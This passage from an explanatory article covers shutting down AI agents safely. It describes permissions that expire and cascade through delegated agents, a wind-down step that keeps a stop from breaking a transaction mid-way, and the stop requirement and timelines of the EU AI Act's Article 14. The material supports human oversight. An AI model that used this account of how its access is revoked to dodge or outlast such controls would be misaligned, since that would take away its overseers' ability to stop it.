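The architecture also gives every permission an expiry time. If an agent delegates work to another agent, the second can hold only permissions that the first has, and can't keep them longer than the first does. If permissions last five minutes and the controller stops renewing them, a whole chain of agents loses its access within five minutes. This works without any agent's cooperation, even if no monitor has noticed a problem. But a permission that expires mid-transaction can do the same damage as an immediate kill, so the wind-down program is needed here too.

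The evidence so far covers only the part of the system that makes decisions, which took less than ten microseconds per decision in tests. Nobody has yet evaluated the full design with a live agent.

### The EU's stop requirement

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must enable this "as appropriate and proportionate", so the requirement varies with the system and its use.

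Under the article, people decide whether to stop the system, but the article doesn't prescribe how the system should wind down or define a safe state. For the agent changing a password, a safe state might be one where the database and the website have the same password. Killing the agent immediately could leave them with different passwords, so a controlled stop seems closer to what the article requires. A provider could use a fixed wind-down or a learned one if it can show that the result is safe.

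These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many software agents, including one that handles a shop's refunds, would probably not count as high-risk.

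The regulation also clarifies that AI has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A learned model that chooses a robot's recovery action seems to fit that description. The Commission must write the relevant AI requirements for machinery into the EU's separate machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.
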